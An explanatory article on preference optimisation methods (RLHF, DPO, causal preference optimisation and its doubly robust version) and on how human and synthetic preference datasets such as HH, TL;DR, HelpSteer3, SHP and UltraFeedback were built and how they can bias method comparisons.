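# Synthetic and human-written datasets for testing preference optimisation

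## What is being tested when preference optimisation methods are compared?

Preference optimisation trains a language model to produce text that people respond to more favourably. It comes late in a model's development, after the model has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. That skill alone does not make the model helpful, because the most likely continuation of a question on a web page may be another question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the judgements of about 40 contractors to retrain OpenAI's GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original with 175 billion.

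A language model assigns a probability to every possible text and generates text by sampling from that distribution. Viewed this way, the model is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Preference optimisation makes the policy more likely to produce texts that readers like.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) put 51 post-training algorithms into one code base, and complains that each paper proposing an algorithm reports results on its own choice of models, datasets and tests. Anyone who wants to know which method is better has to work out what those results measure.

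### Two kinds of data

A *paired preference dataset* consists of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The prompt might be a question about getting red wine out of a carpet, the preferred answer an instruction to blot the stain and dab it with cold water, and the rejected answer a paragraph on the history of carpets. The label records which answer was preferred, but not by how much. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested their method on the Helpful and Harmless dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The dataset contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two replies from a language model and a label showing which one a person preferred.

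In a *direct outcome dataset*, each sample is one text and one numerical response to it, such as a forum comment with 14 upvotes, or a comment that a reader has marked 1 for hateful or 0 for harmless. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, report that the public repository Hugging Face then held thousands of direct outcome datasets and fewer than 50 paired ones. Direct outcome data is also easier to make, because a reader only has to mark the text. To turn a hateful comment into a pair, somebody has to write an acceptable alternative, which the model then learns to produce.

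Votes can be converted into pairs, but not the reverse. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers make pairs by setting a highly upvoted Reddit comment against one with few upvotes.

### With and without an outcome model

An *outcome model* predicts a reader's response from the text alone. With direct outcome data, fitting one is ordinary regression: texts go in and numbers come out. Paired data contain no numbers, so the usual approach assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a reader preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

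$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the classic method that depends on an outcome model, called a reward model in this setting. Ouyang and colleagues worked in three steps. First, they fine-tuned the model on good answers that contractors wrote to sample prompts. Next, contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. In the last step, which required no human labelling, the policy generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and the proximal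 policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

RLHF maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a *reference policy*, usually the model before this training. The divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards texts unlike any that the reward model has learned from, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

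The outcome model therefore has to predict scores accurately for texts that no reader has scored, and its accuracy depends on how the data were produced. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, imagine users who write their own prompts and then rate the answers. Medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model fitted to those ratings can wrongly predict that non-experts will like jargon too.

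*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does away with the separate reward model. Their starting point is the penalised RLHF objective, for which the best possible policy has a known form: it multiplies the reference policy's probability for each text by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Read backwards, that formula gives the score of a text in terms of the policy:

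$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor, which nobody can compute in practice because it is a sum over all possible texts. But it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the factor drops out of the difference between their scores. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model leaves a loss with no reward model in it, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and the average runs over the dataset:

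$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both measured against the reference policy. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. With $\beta = 1$, a pair has a weight of 0.2 in the next update if the policy has already doubled the preferred answer's probability and halved the rejected one's, and a weight of 0.8 if it has done the opposite.

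DPO fits a score to the data just as RLHF fits its reward model. The score is the log-ratio inside the loss, hence the DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Unlike RLHF, DPO does not first train a separate outcome model and then optimise against it. DPO also needs pairs. For direct outcome data, Lin and colleagues devised causal preference optimisation (CPO), which uses the observed responses without an outcome model, and a doubly robust version (DR-CPO), which adds one.

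### The parts of a test

Experimenters compare two preference optimisation methods by training two copies of one model, each with a different method, on texts and responses to them. They then give both copies the same prompts, and a *judge*, a person or language model, decides which output is better. A method's *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its output.

Lin and colleagues ran their main tests this way, with GPT-4 as the judge. Since direct outcome data have no prompts, they cut each evaluation text off at a random point and had the competing models continue it. They made 2,000 of these comparisons per dataset. At that sample size, chance alone can move a win rate by about two percentage points in either direction, so a 55% win rate is evidence of a difference between the models, but a 51% win rate could be due to chance.

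Zhang and Ranganath (2025) make a theoretical case for measuring methods by win rate. In *Preference learning made easy*, they require an evaluation to give a higher score to a text that is more likely to win its comparison, and to weight each comparison in proportion to how often it would occur. They prove that only the win rate meets both requirements, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities. But a win rate, as they define it, is an average over particular prompts, against a particular opponent and with a particular judge, so changing any of these can change the number.

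Rafailov and colleagues found that the wording of the judge's prompt changed which method won when they compared DPO's summaries of Reddit posts with PPO's. When they asked GPT-4 which summary was better, it chose DPO's 47% of the time. When the prompt also asked which was more concise, it chose DPO's 54% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, but they agreed with one another on only 65% of these comparisons, so they weren't a fixed standard either.

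### How a dataset can decide the winner

The training data can also skew a result, though less visibly. Suppose a library wants a model that writes reminders about overdue books. It has 400 old reminders, each with a reader's score from 0 to 10. Half contain a word of thanks, are 30 words long and average 7 points. The other half have no thanks, are 20 words long and average 5. Readers like the thanks, but every reminder with thanks is also ten words longer, so two outcome models fit the data equally well. One adds 2 points for thanks, and the other adds 0.2 points for each extra word. Say training happens to produce the second, which predicts a perfect 10 for any 45-word reminder.

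Method A optimises against this outcome model, and its policy learns to pad its reminders. Method B has no outcome model. It raises the probability of the old reminders according to their scores, and its policy includes thanks because the well-liked reminders did. A judge who shares the readers' taste prefers B's reminders, and the experimenters report that B is the better method.

If the library instead has 400 reminders in which thanks and length vary independently, the outcome model can learn that thanks are what counts. Method A can then look for good reminders of kinds that nobody has written yet, which B cannot score, and A may well win. Neither method has changed between the two tests. A penalty for straying from the reference policy would have limited the padding in the first test, but it would not have corrected the mistake behind it. More reminders from the first source would not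 have helped either, because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe, the data cannot separate the effects of two features that always occur together in a text.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give the general version of this for RLHF and DPO. With unlimited data, and with reward and policy models flexible enough for their tasks, the two methods produce equally good policies. If the reward model cannot represent readers' true scores but the policy model can represent the best policy, DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes strictly better. In the reverse case, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. They tested both cases on the small model GPT-2 Large by freezing layers so that training could not adjust them. An online version of DPO, which trains on fresh outputs of the policy, beat RLHF when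 most of the reward model was frozen, but RLHF won when half of the policy was frozen. Frozen layers are a reasonable substitute for a difficult dataset, since the theory treats a reward model left poor by limited data as a case of the same gap.

Although data that hide what readers respond to can ruin an outcome model, scarce data can favour one. Shi and colleagues also construct a task in which only $k$ out of $d$ features of a text affect the reader's score. From $n$ samples, a reward model restricted to a few features can reduce its error to the order of $k \log d / n$, while DPO's implicit score cannot do better than the order of $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, these are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$. In their experiments, learning a separate reward model also worked better than DPO's implicit reward learning as the number of samples shrank.

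So when B beats A on some dataset, the win rate alone cannot show whether the result is due to the method or the data. B may be making better use of readers' responses, in which case it should also win on other texts. Or the dataset may have given A's outcome model little to learn from, in which case B would lose elsewhere.

Comparisons of PPO-based RLHF with DPO show how hard this question is to answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did better on tasks that included continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Ivison and colleagues trained models with both methods on the same five datasets and found that PPO did better on average on each one. PPO improved results in mathematics by up to 2.5%, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Shi and colleagues attributed DPO's earlier advantage to a weak reward model. That cannot be the whole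 explanation, because DPO still did better on the film-review task when Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO with the true reward.

Comparisons also test how well each method was trained. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a comparison in which PPO came out ahead once it was carefully tuned. Zhang and Ranganath likewise found that, among methods that directly optimise win rate, such as RLHF, how well the optimisation succeeded predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. For a fair comparison, researchers have to rule out poor training before attributing a weak result to the method or the data.

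Holding either the method or the dataset fixed makes the problem smaller. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses only DPO and varies the dataset, on the grounds that what a dataset needs depends heavily on the method. Comparing methods requires fixing the dataset instead, but with only one dataset, it remains unclear how much the result depends on that dataset. Lin and colleagues tested their method on more than one. The version with an outcome model appeared to do better on real social-media comments, while the version without it did better on texts assembled by a program. They suspected that readers' responses to the assembled texts were hard to predict.

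## How are the datasets built, and what makes one synthetic?

For one of their datasets, Lin and colleagues used texts that a program had assembled from human-written passages, and people responded to these texts. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had language models write answers to instructions and GPT-4 rate them. Researchers call both kinds of data synthetic, even though people wrote all the passages and gave all the responses in Lin and colleagues' dataset.

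The word "synthetic" can refer to any of three choices made in building a dataset: who wrote the texts, who responded to them, and how the texts reached their readers. A dataset can be artificial in one respect and natural in the other two.

### Three choices behind a dataset

The writer may be a person with their own purposes, such as someone answering a question on a forum. It may also be a program that assembles passages people wrote in advance, or a language model that generates the whole text.

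The labels may come from hired raters, visitors voting on a website, a language model, or a formula, such as one that gives a film review a point for each word of praise. Labels from a model or a formula are called *simulated labels*.

How texts reach readers is easier to overlook. The library from the earlier example might have a blunt reminder and a polite one, and ask borrowers to score them. If a coin toss decides who gets which, the two groups of borrowers are alike on average, and any difference in the scores beyond chance comes from the reminders. If borrowers choose which one to open, people who dislike fuss may open the blunt one and score it highly, in which case the scores partly reflect differences between the readers.

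Comparing answers in pairs reduces this problem when one person judges both, because a generous rater is generous to both. It doesn't remove the problem, though. In a hypothetical example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts would still pick the answer with more jargon.

### Answers from models, choices from people

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Helpful and Harmless dataset was built from live conversations. A crowdworker types a message to one of Anthropic's language models, perhaps asking for help with a letter, and the model returns two replies. The crowdworker picks the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continues from there. Each choice adds a comparison to the dataset, and a typical conversation yields about four. For the harmlessness half, crowdworkers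 tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply.

The comparisons came in three batches:

- An early model produced the replies for 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.
- For another 52,000 and 2,000, a reward model trained on the early batch screened the candidates, usually 16 at a time, before crowdworkers saw any.
- The last 22,000, all on helpfulness, used models that Anthropic retrained roughly every week on the growing data.

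The total is about 162,000, close to the 170,000 dialogues that Rafailov and colleagues reported. Crowdworkers' early choices also influenced which texts appeared later.

Anthropic let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and chose which workers to keep based on their writing rather than their judgement. At one stage, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues later found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, while random choices would agree on 50%. The crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

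Because models wrote all the replies, a reward model trained on them can fail on human writing. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a test question about American presidential elections with two possible replies. One admitted to not knowing the answer, and the other was a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The reward models scored the second much higher. The researchers suggest that the models may have made this mistake because they were trained only on model-written samples.

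To build OpenAI's summarisation dataset, usually called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started with Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), to limit the effect of length on quality. For each post, they collected summaries from various models, along with the writer's own, and sent pairs to hired labelers. Before seeing the post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. The labeler then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

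This process produced 64,832 comparisons. OpenAI trained the labelers, gave them feedback and dismissed the weakest. On one closely studied subset, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. But most comparisons received only one label, and labelers agreed with each other on only 72% of the training data, so a second labeler would have reversed more than a quarter of the labels.

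TL;DR is also less purely model-written than HH. About 44% of the training pairs for Stiennon and colleagues' final reward model include the summary by the post's own author, according to their list of sources. The two summaries in such a pair can differ in every way that a model's style differs from a Reddit user's. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the post authors' own 61% of the time, so the human text was not always the better one.

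*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a newer dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, keeps the same division of labour with much stricter judging. The researchers started from messages that real users had sent to chatbots, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one. In longer conversations, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with new ones from the pool to keep its writing out of the data, so a user's follow-up question may refer to a reply that is no longer there.

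Between three and five annotators judged each pair independently, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and gave a short written reason. Science questions required annotators with a relevant degree, and code questions required annotators with software engineering experience. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and the rules barred them from using language models.

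A filter then turned the ratings into labels by keeping the three closest ratings for each sample and rounding their average. For example, if four annotators gave 2, 2, 1 and −3, the filter kept 2, 2 and 1 and rounded their average of 1.67 to 2. It discarded the sample if the three closest ratings were more than two points apart. The final dataset has 40,476 samples: 46% general, 22% on code, 20% in languages other than English and 12% on science and mathematics.

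Agreement between annotators in the final data is high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the filter removed the ratings and samples with the most disagreement. Such filtering gives an outcome model cleaner labels to learn from, but it also makes readers look more predictable than they are.

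Ratings may also depend on which company manages the annotators. Those from the contractor Scale AI clustered around "better" for one answer or the other, while those from Translated, which handled the multilingual questions, clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors trained their annotators differently, though the multilingual questions may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers.

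### Comments from people, preferences from votes

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains questions and answers from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from baking to law. Each sample has a post asking a question, two comments in reply, and a label for the preferred comment. The labels are inferred from votes that users had already cast, so nobody had to hire raters.

A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. The simplest rule is to prefer the comment with more votes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) labelled Reddit comments this way, and *WorldPM* (2025) formed pairs from upvotes minus downvotes on Reddit, Quora and StackExchange. This rule favours early comments, which have longer to collect votes.

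SHP therefore also uses posting times. According to Hugging Face's documentation page, *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, a higher score shows a preference only if the comment was not posted before the other. Suppose a comment posted at 9 a.m. scores 20 and another posted at noon scores 35. The noon comment scored higher despite having less time to collect votes, so the dataset includes the pair and marks the noon comment as preferred. If the scores were reversed, the pair would be excluded, because the morning comment could have scored higher just because it was visible for longer.

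The makers also required a score of at least 10 for the post and 2 for each comment, dropped edited posts, and excluded comments by moderators and by the person who asked the question. This left 385,563 pairs.

The timing rule ensures that the preferred comment is never the earlier one, so any habit typical of late comments, such as correcting what others have said, can look like something readers reward.

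The rule also does not control who votes, since Reddit users choose which forums to visit, which posts to open and how far down to read. *ComPO* (2024), which applies the same timing rule to other Reddit data, gives the example of two comments that would get very different votes in a liberal forum and a conservative one. SHP limits this problem by comparing comments only under the same post. Even so, the two comments may have had different voters, because some people may have read the thread only before the later comment was posted. Scores are also public, and Hugging Face warns that a high score attracts further upvotes, so the label partly reflects the influence of earlier votes.

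Even so, the votes are far from random. According to Hugging Face, a language model fine-tuned on the data can pick the preferred comment about 72% to 73% of the time overall, and 65% to 80% of the time on individual forums.

### Answers and labels from models

UltraFeedback uses a language model to judge answers, unlike HH, TL;DR and HelpSteer3, which use people. Cui and colleagues took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which included GPT-4, ChatGPT and several versions of Meta's Llama. They also gave each model a guiding principle, such as honesty, to make the answers more varied. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written criteria and giving its reasons. This produced 255,864 scored answers, from which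 the researchers formed 340,025 pairs.

The choice of models addresses the problem in the library example, where reminders with thanks were always longer. If every answer in one style came from a strong model, an outcome model could learn to score the style instead of the quality. Cui and colleagues therefore included models of different sizes from the same family, so that similar styles would appear in both good and bad answers. Researchers who use existing forum comments can't choose the writers in this way, because the comments have already been written.

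Replacing the raters with GPT-4 can bias the scores, because GPT-4 also wrote some of the answers it scored. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that it favours its own answers and those from models trained to respond like it.

The ratings still contain a good deal of information about human taste. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four datasets with human labels, including TL;DR, SHP and the helpfulness half of HH. It picked the human-preferred text 65% to 68% of the time. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, an independent reward model agreed with 70% to 80% of the recorded preferences in UltraFeedback, and with a similar share in an earlier, human-labelled HelpSteer dataset. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes, but the comparison gives no sign that GPT-4's labels were much less reliable than the human ones.

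People still wrote many of UltraFeedback's instructions. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), a study of what a fixed budget buys, automated that step too. A small model writes the user's message as a randomly chosen persona, then writes two candidate replies, and a second model votes 32 times on which reply is better. On helpfulness, 92% of the votes matched the majority for their pair, though Banerjee and colleagues note that a consistent judge can still differ from people.

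A label can be chosen before the text is written. In *PrefPalette* (2025), a language model rewrites real Reddit comments at five levels of an attribute such as supportiveness. With 100 comments from each of 680 forums, this gives 340,000 texts. If the model followed its instructions, the requested levels show which of two versions is more supportive, so nobody needs to compare the texts.

### What "human" can mean

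| Dataset | Who wrote the texts | Who gave the responses | How texts reached readers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH (Bai and colleagues) | Language models | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages | About 162,000 comparisons |
| TL;DR (Stiennon and colleagues) | Language models and authors of Reddit posts | Hired labelers | Researchers sent out batches | 64,832 comparisons |
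| HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | 17 language models | Three to five instructed annotators per pair | Contractors supplied annotators, with specialists for some subjects | 40,476 pairs |
| SHP (Hugging Face) | Reddit users | Reddit voters | Readers chose what to read | 385,563 pairs |
| UltraFeedback (Cui and colleagues) | 17 language models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 rated every answer | 340,025 pairs |
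| Synthetic helpfulness data (Banerjee and colleagues) | One language model, which also wrote the users' messages | A second language model | The second model judged every pair | About 105,000 pairs |
| Rewritten comments (*PrefPalette*) | A language model, starting from Reddit comments | Nobody: the label is the level requested | No readers | 680,000 pairs |

HH, TL;DR and HelpSteer3 count as human preference data, although models wrote most or all of the texts that people compared. SHP is the only dataset in the table with both human texts and human responses, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) contrasts it with HH for that reason. *VPO* (2024), a method that takes the number of votes into account, was tested on SHP and a version of UltraFeedback. The paper uses "human preference" even more loosely, calling both "human preference datasets"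 while explaining that GPT-4 scored the second.

A comparison of "human" with "synthetic" data can therefore refer to the texts, the labels or both. HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback differ mainly in their labels, since language models wrote the answers in both. SHP and HH differ in who wrote the texts, who judged them and how the texts reached readers. If one method did better on SHP and another on HH, the result alone would not show which of these differences caused it.

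Even datasets with human labels can have little in common. A HelpSteer3 label comes from several people who read both answers under written guidelines, while an SHP label comes from an unknown number of voters who may have chosen an answer because it was funny. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that how a preference arose matters at least as much as whether a human was involved.

### What each kind of data is good for

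Model-written labels are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled comparison costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers, and that one from their own pipeline costs one or two cents. The human figure is rough, and HelpSteer3 presumably cost more per comparison because it used several qualified annotators for each pair. Human data can also be nearly free to label if people have already voted for their own reasons, as in SHP.

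If a formula produced the responses, experimenters can compute the true score of any text, including text that a policy generates after training, so they can measure an outcome model's error directly. With human labels, they have to judge the model against people who disagree with each other. On TL;DR, even a perfect predictor of the average labeler would often contradict an individual one. The drawback of using a formula is that whoever writes it also decides how easy it is to learn.

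How realistic a dataset is depends on what it should resemble. SHP shows how people write outside a research study and what other people approve of in that setting, so it is a natural test for a method meant to improve forum comments. A chatbot's replies look more like the texts in HelpSteer3 or UltraFeedback, and an outcome model that will score such replies should learn from similar ones. Anthropic's election question showed the opposite mismatch.

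Experimenters can also control the features of assembled and model-written texts. They can vary one feature while holding others steady, as *PrefPalette* does when it produces five versions of the same comment, or combine features that rarely occur together in ordinary writing. CPO depends on how probable a text was, which experimenters can compute exactly if they have full access to the model that wrote it. For a Reddit comment, they can only estimate this probability.

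## How do causal preference optimisation and its doubly robust version work?

A forum comment may collect upvotes because it is well put, or because the people who opened the thread would have liked almost anything on that subject. Training a policy to imitate the comment does not give it the same readers. Lin and colleagues therefore treat preference optimisation as a causal problem, and ask how people would respond to a policy's texts if their tastes had no influence on what they read. Causal preference optimisation (CPO) estimates this by reweighting people's existing responses, and the doubly robust version (DR-CPO) adds an outcome model.

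### The quantity to maximise

Let $Y_i(x)$ be the response that reader $i$ would give to text $x$. Statisticians call this a *potential outcome*, because most of these responses never happen. Each reader has one for every possible text, but the data contain only the response to the text they actually read. Averaging over all readers gives

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y(x)]$$

which is the average response if everyone read $x$. It can differ from the average response of the people who did read it. If half of the library's borrowers would give a blunt reminder 8 points and the other half would give it 2, $g$ is 5 for that reminder. But if only the first half choose to open it, the dataset shows an average of 8, and an outcome model trained on it will predict 8.

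A policy $f$ gives each text a probability $P^f(x)$. Its value is the average of $g$ over the texts it writes:

$$V(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P^f}[g(X)] = \sum_x P^f(x)\, g(x)$$

Suppose the library's policy writes a polite reminder 80% of the time and a blunt one 20% of the time, and $g$ is 7 for the polite reminder and 5 for the blunt one. The policy's value $V(f)$ is then $0.8 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 5 = 6.6$. Both methods search for a policy with as high a value as possible. Experimenters could measure $V(f)$ by showing the policy's texts to readers, but training changes the policy thousands of times, and each change would require new readers.

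### Reweighting old responses

The responses at hand are to texts from another distribution, $P^R$. To use them, CPO multiplies and divides each term of the sum by $P^R(x)$:

$$V(f) = \sum_x P^R(x)\,\frac{P^f(x)}{P^R(x)}\,g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P^R}[w(X)\,g(X)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P^f(x)}{P^R(x)}$$

The ratio $w(x)$ is the *importance weight*. It is large for texts that the policy writes more often than they occur in the data, and small for texts that the policy has mostly given up. Replacing the average over $P^R$ with an average over the $n$ samples gives the CPO estimate:

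$$\hat V_{\text{CPO}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,Y_i$$

If half of the library's old reminders are polite and half are blunt, their plain average score is 6. The polite ones have a weight of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ and the blunt ones a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. The weighted average is $0.5 \times 1.6 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 5 = 6.6$, which equals the policy's true value even though no reader has seen the policy's own reminders.

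Training follows the gradient of the estimate, the direction in which small changes to the policy raise it fastest:

$$\nabla \hat V_{\text{CPO}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,Y_i\,\nabla \log P^f(X_i)$$

Training raises the probability of each text in the dataset in proportion to the text's response and its current weight. With equal weights, a text that scored 70 gets a somewhat stronger push than one that scored 50. With unlimited data, the part of the push that all texts share would cancel out, because the probabilities of all texts must sum to one. With a limited dataset it doesn't cancel, so training can raise the policy's estimated value by making every text in the dataset more probable, including the ones that readers disliked.

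### Random assignment

The derivation needs the responses in the data to average $g(x)$ for each text $x$, as they do when chance decides who reads what.

*Text-Transport* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2023) had set out this reasoning a year earlier. It used importance weights to transfer findings about readers from one body of text to another. It counts any crowdsourced dataset as a randomised experiment if the dataset's makers assigned the texts to crowdworkers at random, even if the people who wrote the texts chose freely what to write. For example, a crowdworker who marks comments as hateful or harmless takes the next comment in the queue and has no say in which it is.

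Not all human-labelled data meets the randomisation condition. SHP doesn't, because Reddit users choose their threads. In HelpSteer3, annotators with relevant degrees judged the science questions, so those ratings only reflect specialists' opinions of the answers. Even with perfect randomisation, $g$ is an average over the crowdworkers, whose preferences may differ from those of the policy's eventual readers.

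Random assignment also doesn't show which part of a text readers responded to. *Text-Transport*, by Lin and colleagues, notes that optimism in a text usually comes with positive emotion, so an experiment that assigns whole texts measures their combined effect. CPO can still be used because it weights whole texts, whatever the reason readers liked them, but an outcome model has to separate the effects of such features before it can score new texts. In the library example, it would have to distinguish the effect of thanks from that of length, because every reminder with thanks was also longer.

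### Overlap

The other assumption, *overlap*, is that any text the policy might write had some chance of appearing in the data. In symbols, $P^R(x) > 0$ wherever $P^f(x) > 0$. If the library's policy puts 10% of its probability on rhyming reminders, and the old reminders never rhymed, CPO has no rhyming samples to reweight. Researchers met the same problem when they used records of past choices, such as which advertisement a website showed, to evaluate a new way of choosing. According to *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), the estimate is then off by the average response to the missing choices, multiplied by the probability that the new policy makes one of them. If borrowers would give rhyming reminders 6 points, the library's estimate is 0.6 points too low.

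CPO in effect assumes that readers would give a score of zero to any text missing from the dataset. If scores run from 0 to 100, this gives the policy a reason to stay close to the dataset, because zero is the lowest score. But if a harmless comment scores 0 and a hateful one −1, zero is the highest score, and the policy can reach the best possible estimate by writing texts that nobody has judged. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that data with such gaps can drastically mislead learning.

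A language model gives every text at least a tiny probability, so overlap tends to fail partially rather than completely. *Text-Transport* mentions technical manuals and Shakespearean poetry as kinds of text that may differ too much for importance weights to connect them. Texts assembled by a program are a harder case, because a program that draws on a fixed stock of passages could not have produced most of the sentences that a policy can write.

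### Why the weights are unstable

The probability of the text under the policy, $P^f(x)$, is easy to compute by multiplying the probabilities the policy gives to each successive token. $P^R(x)$ is usually unknown, so Lin and colleagues estimate it.

Small differences between the two probabilities compound with every token. If the policy gives each token in a 50-token text a probability 5% higher than $P^R$ does, the text's weight is $1.05^{50}$, or about 11. If the policy's probabilities are 5% lower, the weight is about 0.08. Two texts with similar probability ratios for each token can therefore differ more than a hundredfold in their influence on the estimate. Errors in estimating $P^R$ compound in the same way.

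Lin and colleagues ran into this problem in *Text-Transport* when they used ratings of Reddit comments to estimate how hateful readers would find comments on Gab, another social network. They obtained one set of weights by prompting GPT-3 to imitate each site and using the probabilities it gave each comment. For another, they trained a classifier to tell the two sites' comments apart. If such a classifier gives a comment an 80% chance of coming from Gab, and the two collections are equally large, the weight is $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The typical error was 0.94 standard deviations of the target responses with GPT-3's weights and 0.26 with the classifier's. A model that predicted the responses directly, without weights, had an error of 0.35, so it did better than GPT-3's unstable weights. On EmoBank, a collection of sentences that crowdworkers had rated for positive or negative feeling, GPT-3's weights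 did best, with an error of 0.38, compared with 0.83 for the classifier's weights and 0.90 for the prediction model.

### Adding an outcome model

DR-CPO uses an outcome model $\hat g(x)$, which estimates $g(x)$ from the text, to make the estimate steadier:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat g(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,\big(Y_i - \hat g(X_i)\big)$$

The sum on the left is the *outcome term*. The policy writes $m$ new texts $\tilde X_j$, and the outcome model scores them. This needs no human labour, so $m$ can be much larger than $n$. The sum on the right is a correction. For each text in the dataset, it takes the difference between the reader's response and the model's prediction, and weights it as CPO would weight the response itself. If the model overestimates responses to the kind of text that the policy writes, the differences are negative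 and lower the estimate.

Suppose the library's outcome model predicts 8 for polite reminders, when the true outcome is 7, and correctly predicts 5 for blunt ones. The outcome term is $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 5 = 7.4$. The correction is half of $1.6 \times (7 - 8)$, or −0.8. Their sum is 6.6, which is the true value.

Now suppose the outcome model is right but the weights are wrong, because the library believes that only 40% of its old reminders were polite. The weights become 2 and 0.33, and CPO's estimate rises to 7.8. DR-CPO still gives 6.6 on average, because the differences between the observed outcomes and a correct model's predictions average zero under any weights.

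The general result takes one line of algebra. If $\hat w$ is the estimated weight and $w$ the true one, the expected value of the DR-CPO estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}(f)] = V(f) + \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P^R}\Big[\big(\hat w(X) - w(X)\big)\big(g(X) - \hat g(X)\big)\Big]$$

The bias is the average product of the two errors, so it is zero if either the weights or the outcome model is right, which is what *doubly robust* means. The idea is much older than CPO. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, brought it from statistics to problems such as choosing advertisements, and proved that the bias there has the same product form. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, have since built a doubly robust method for paired data.

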